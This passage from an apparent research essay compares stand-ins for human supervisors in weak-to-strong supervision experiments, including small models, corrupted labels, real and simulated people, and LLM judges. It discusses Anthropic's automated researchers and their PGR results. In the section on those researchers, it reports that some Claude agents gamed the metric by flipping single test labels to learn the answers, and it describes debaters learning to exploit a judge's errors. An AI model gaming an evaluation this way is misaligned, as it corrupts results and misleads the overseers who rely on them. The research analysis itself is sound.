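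Giving each simulated student a different error rate doesn't solve this, because real students with equal scores can get different questions wrong. One may ignore minus signs, while another may confuse area with perimeter. *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling* (2026) criticises simulations in which students differ only in how often they err. It uses real answers to identify five groups of students with different response patterns, then has a language model simulate each group.

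A simulator that always gives the most common answer behaves like a majority vote, as do the chess models that learned from weak players. To simulate one rater, experimenters should instead sample answers in proportion to how often people give them.

### Are simulated people too predictable?

The simulator and the student are both language models, possibly pretrained on much the same text, so the simulator's errors may be very easy for the student to predict. Such errors can be quite regular. In *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025), GPT-4o-mini took the place of people in a test of whether they noticed newly coined words. It did better than people overall, but half of its errors were on a single word, "velours", and a student could learn that mistake from very few labels.

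High predictability could be useful. The concern is that future models will easily predict their supervisors, and a simulated rater might recreate that situation with today's students. This would be a more realistic test than adding the supervisor's answer to the prompt, which made copying trivial, because the student would have to work out each answer from the item.

A student that already makes the same mistakes as the language model simulating human supervisors will repeat them even without learning anything from the labels. An experimenter might then conclude that human errors are easy to imitate, when the student has only repeated errors common to language models.

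To separate these cases, experimenters could record the student's own answers before training and exclude items on which it already shares the simulator's mistake. They could then have people label a few thousand of the same items and measure how many labels the student needs to learn each supervisor's errors. If the student learns the simulated errors from far fewer labels, the simulation is too easy to copy. A model finetuned on human responses, like Centaur, would probably be a better simulator than an assistant told to act like a person, but it would need human data from a similar task.

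### Human and model judges

Language models also replace people as judges of other models' work. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) compared human ratings with those of several older models, including Claude 2.1. The best models agreed with people on 79% of ratings, but kappas between people and models, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.34 to 0.44. At 79% agreement, a kappa of 0.44 implies that the ratings would be expected to agree about 62% of the time by chance. Kappas between pairs of models ranged from 0.32 to 0.70. There was no separate answer key, so these figures can't show which ratings were wrong.

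In debate, where two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, the type of error matters even more, because debaters can learn to exploit it. Suppose a person and a small model each choose the right side in 80% of debates, but the person errs by trusting confident speakers and the model by trusting long quotations. Debaters trained with the model as judge would learn to quote at length, so their results would be a poor guide to how well a person would judge debaters who had learned to sound confident.

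Accuracy alone can't show whether human and model judges make mistakes on the same debates. Researchers would need to show both judges the same debates, calculate their error consistency, and repeat the comparison after training debaters against each kind of judge. The repeat is needed because the judges' errors might largely overlap at first and then diverge as the debaters adapt.

### What Anthropic's automated researchers tested

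The highest published PGRs come from experiments in which the weak supervisor was a small model, not a person. Claude agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat providing the weak labels and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student.

The agents kept whatever raised PGR with that supervisor, so their methods may depend on the kinds of errors it makes. One method, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps the half of the training examples that score best on several measures, including whether the weak label is predictable from the student's internal representation of the item and whether similar items have the same weak label. This filter removes errors that are irregular in the student's representation, but it treats predictability, the feature people worry about in human errors, as a sign of a good label. For example, if a human rater marked every sarcastic review as positive, those labels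 would be easy to predict and similar reviews would share them, so the filter would tend to keep them.

Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, searches the student's activations for a pattern that behaves like truth and gives little weight to examples where that pattern disagrees with the weak label. It might handle systematic errors better if the pattern tracks the truth. But Canavan and colleagues found that related methods can pick up a more salient feature instead, such as political stance.

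Wen and colleagues tested whether two of the methods worked on other tasks. Anthropic reports that the best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. These tests all used a small model as supervisor, so they don't show whether the methods work with other kinds of supervisor.

Some agents also exploited the known answers by changing the predicted label of a single test item and checking whether PGR rose, which revealed the correct label. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries. Still, any stand-in experiment with an answer key lets human or automated researchers select methods that suit that particular supervisor and test set.

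The trial on Claude Sonnet 4, which produced no significant gain, is weak evidence about stand-ins. Anthropic's summary calls the method used in that trial the agents' most effective, but the technical account gives its PGR as 0.78, so it wasn't the method that had reached 0.97.

Wen and colleagues attribute the result to how they elicited the model's own preferences. Their method corrects weak labels by comparing them with the model's preferences between two responses before training. On the production data, these preferences were too weak to correct the labels much. The researchers had asked the model only for a single-letter choice, and suspect that letting it reason first might have worked better. They don't blame the structure of the supervisor's errors or say who supplied the labels in the production trial. A direct test would run the 0.97 method twice on the same student and items,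 once with labels from people and once with labels from an equally accurate small model.

### The four stand-ins compared

No stand-in is good in every respect. Real human errors are the most realistic, and *NoiseBench* and similar collections already provide some. But those errors come from tasks that careful people can check. Artificial errors give the experimenter the most control but are the least realistic.

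| | Small models | Artificial corruption | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Realism** | Partial. They share some human errors, but the overlap varies by task | Low, unless based on records of human errors | Highest, though current tasks are easier than supervising a superhuman model | Uncertain. They are often too accurate and too alike |
| **Predictability to the student** | Moderate. Students copy many errors, and larger students copy fewer | Set by the experimenter, from random to trivial | Probably high for shared misconceptions and low for slips | Possibly too high, since both are language models |
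| **Known truth** | Yes, on tasks with an answer key | Yes, because the experimenter starts from correct labels | Only if the answers don't come from similar people | Yes, on tasks with an answer key |
| **Cost** | Low | Very low | High | Low, but checking them against people adds to it |
| **Can show** | Whether students can surpass a flawed supervisor, and which methods help | Whether easier imitation harms students when the error rate is fixed | How students respond to mistakes people actually make | How a student might respond to a supervisor it can predict well |
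| **Cannot show** | How much worse results would be with human errors | How easy human errors are to imitate | How people will err on work that nobody can check | Whether real people would make the same errors |
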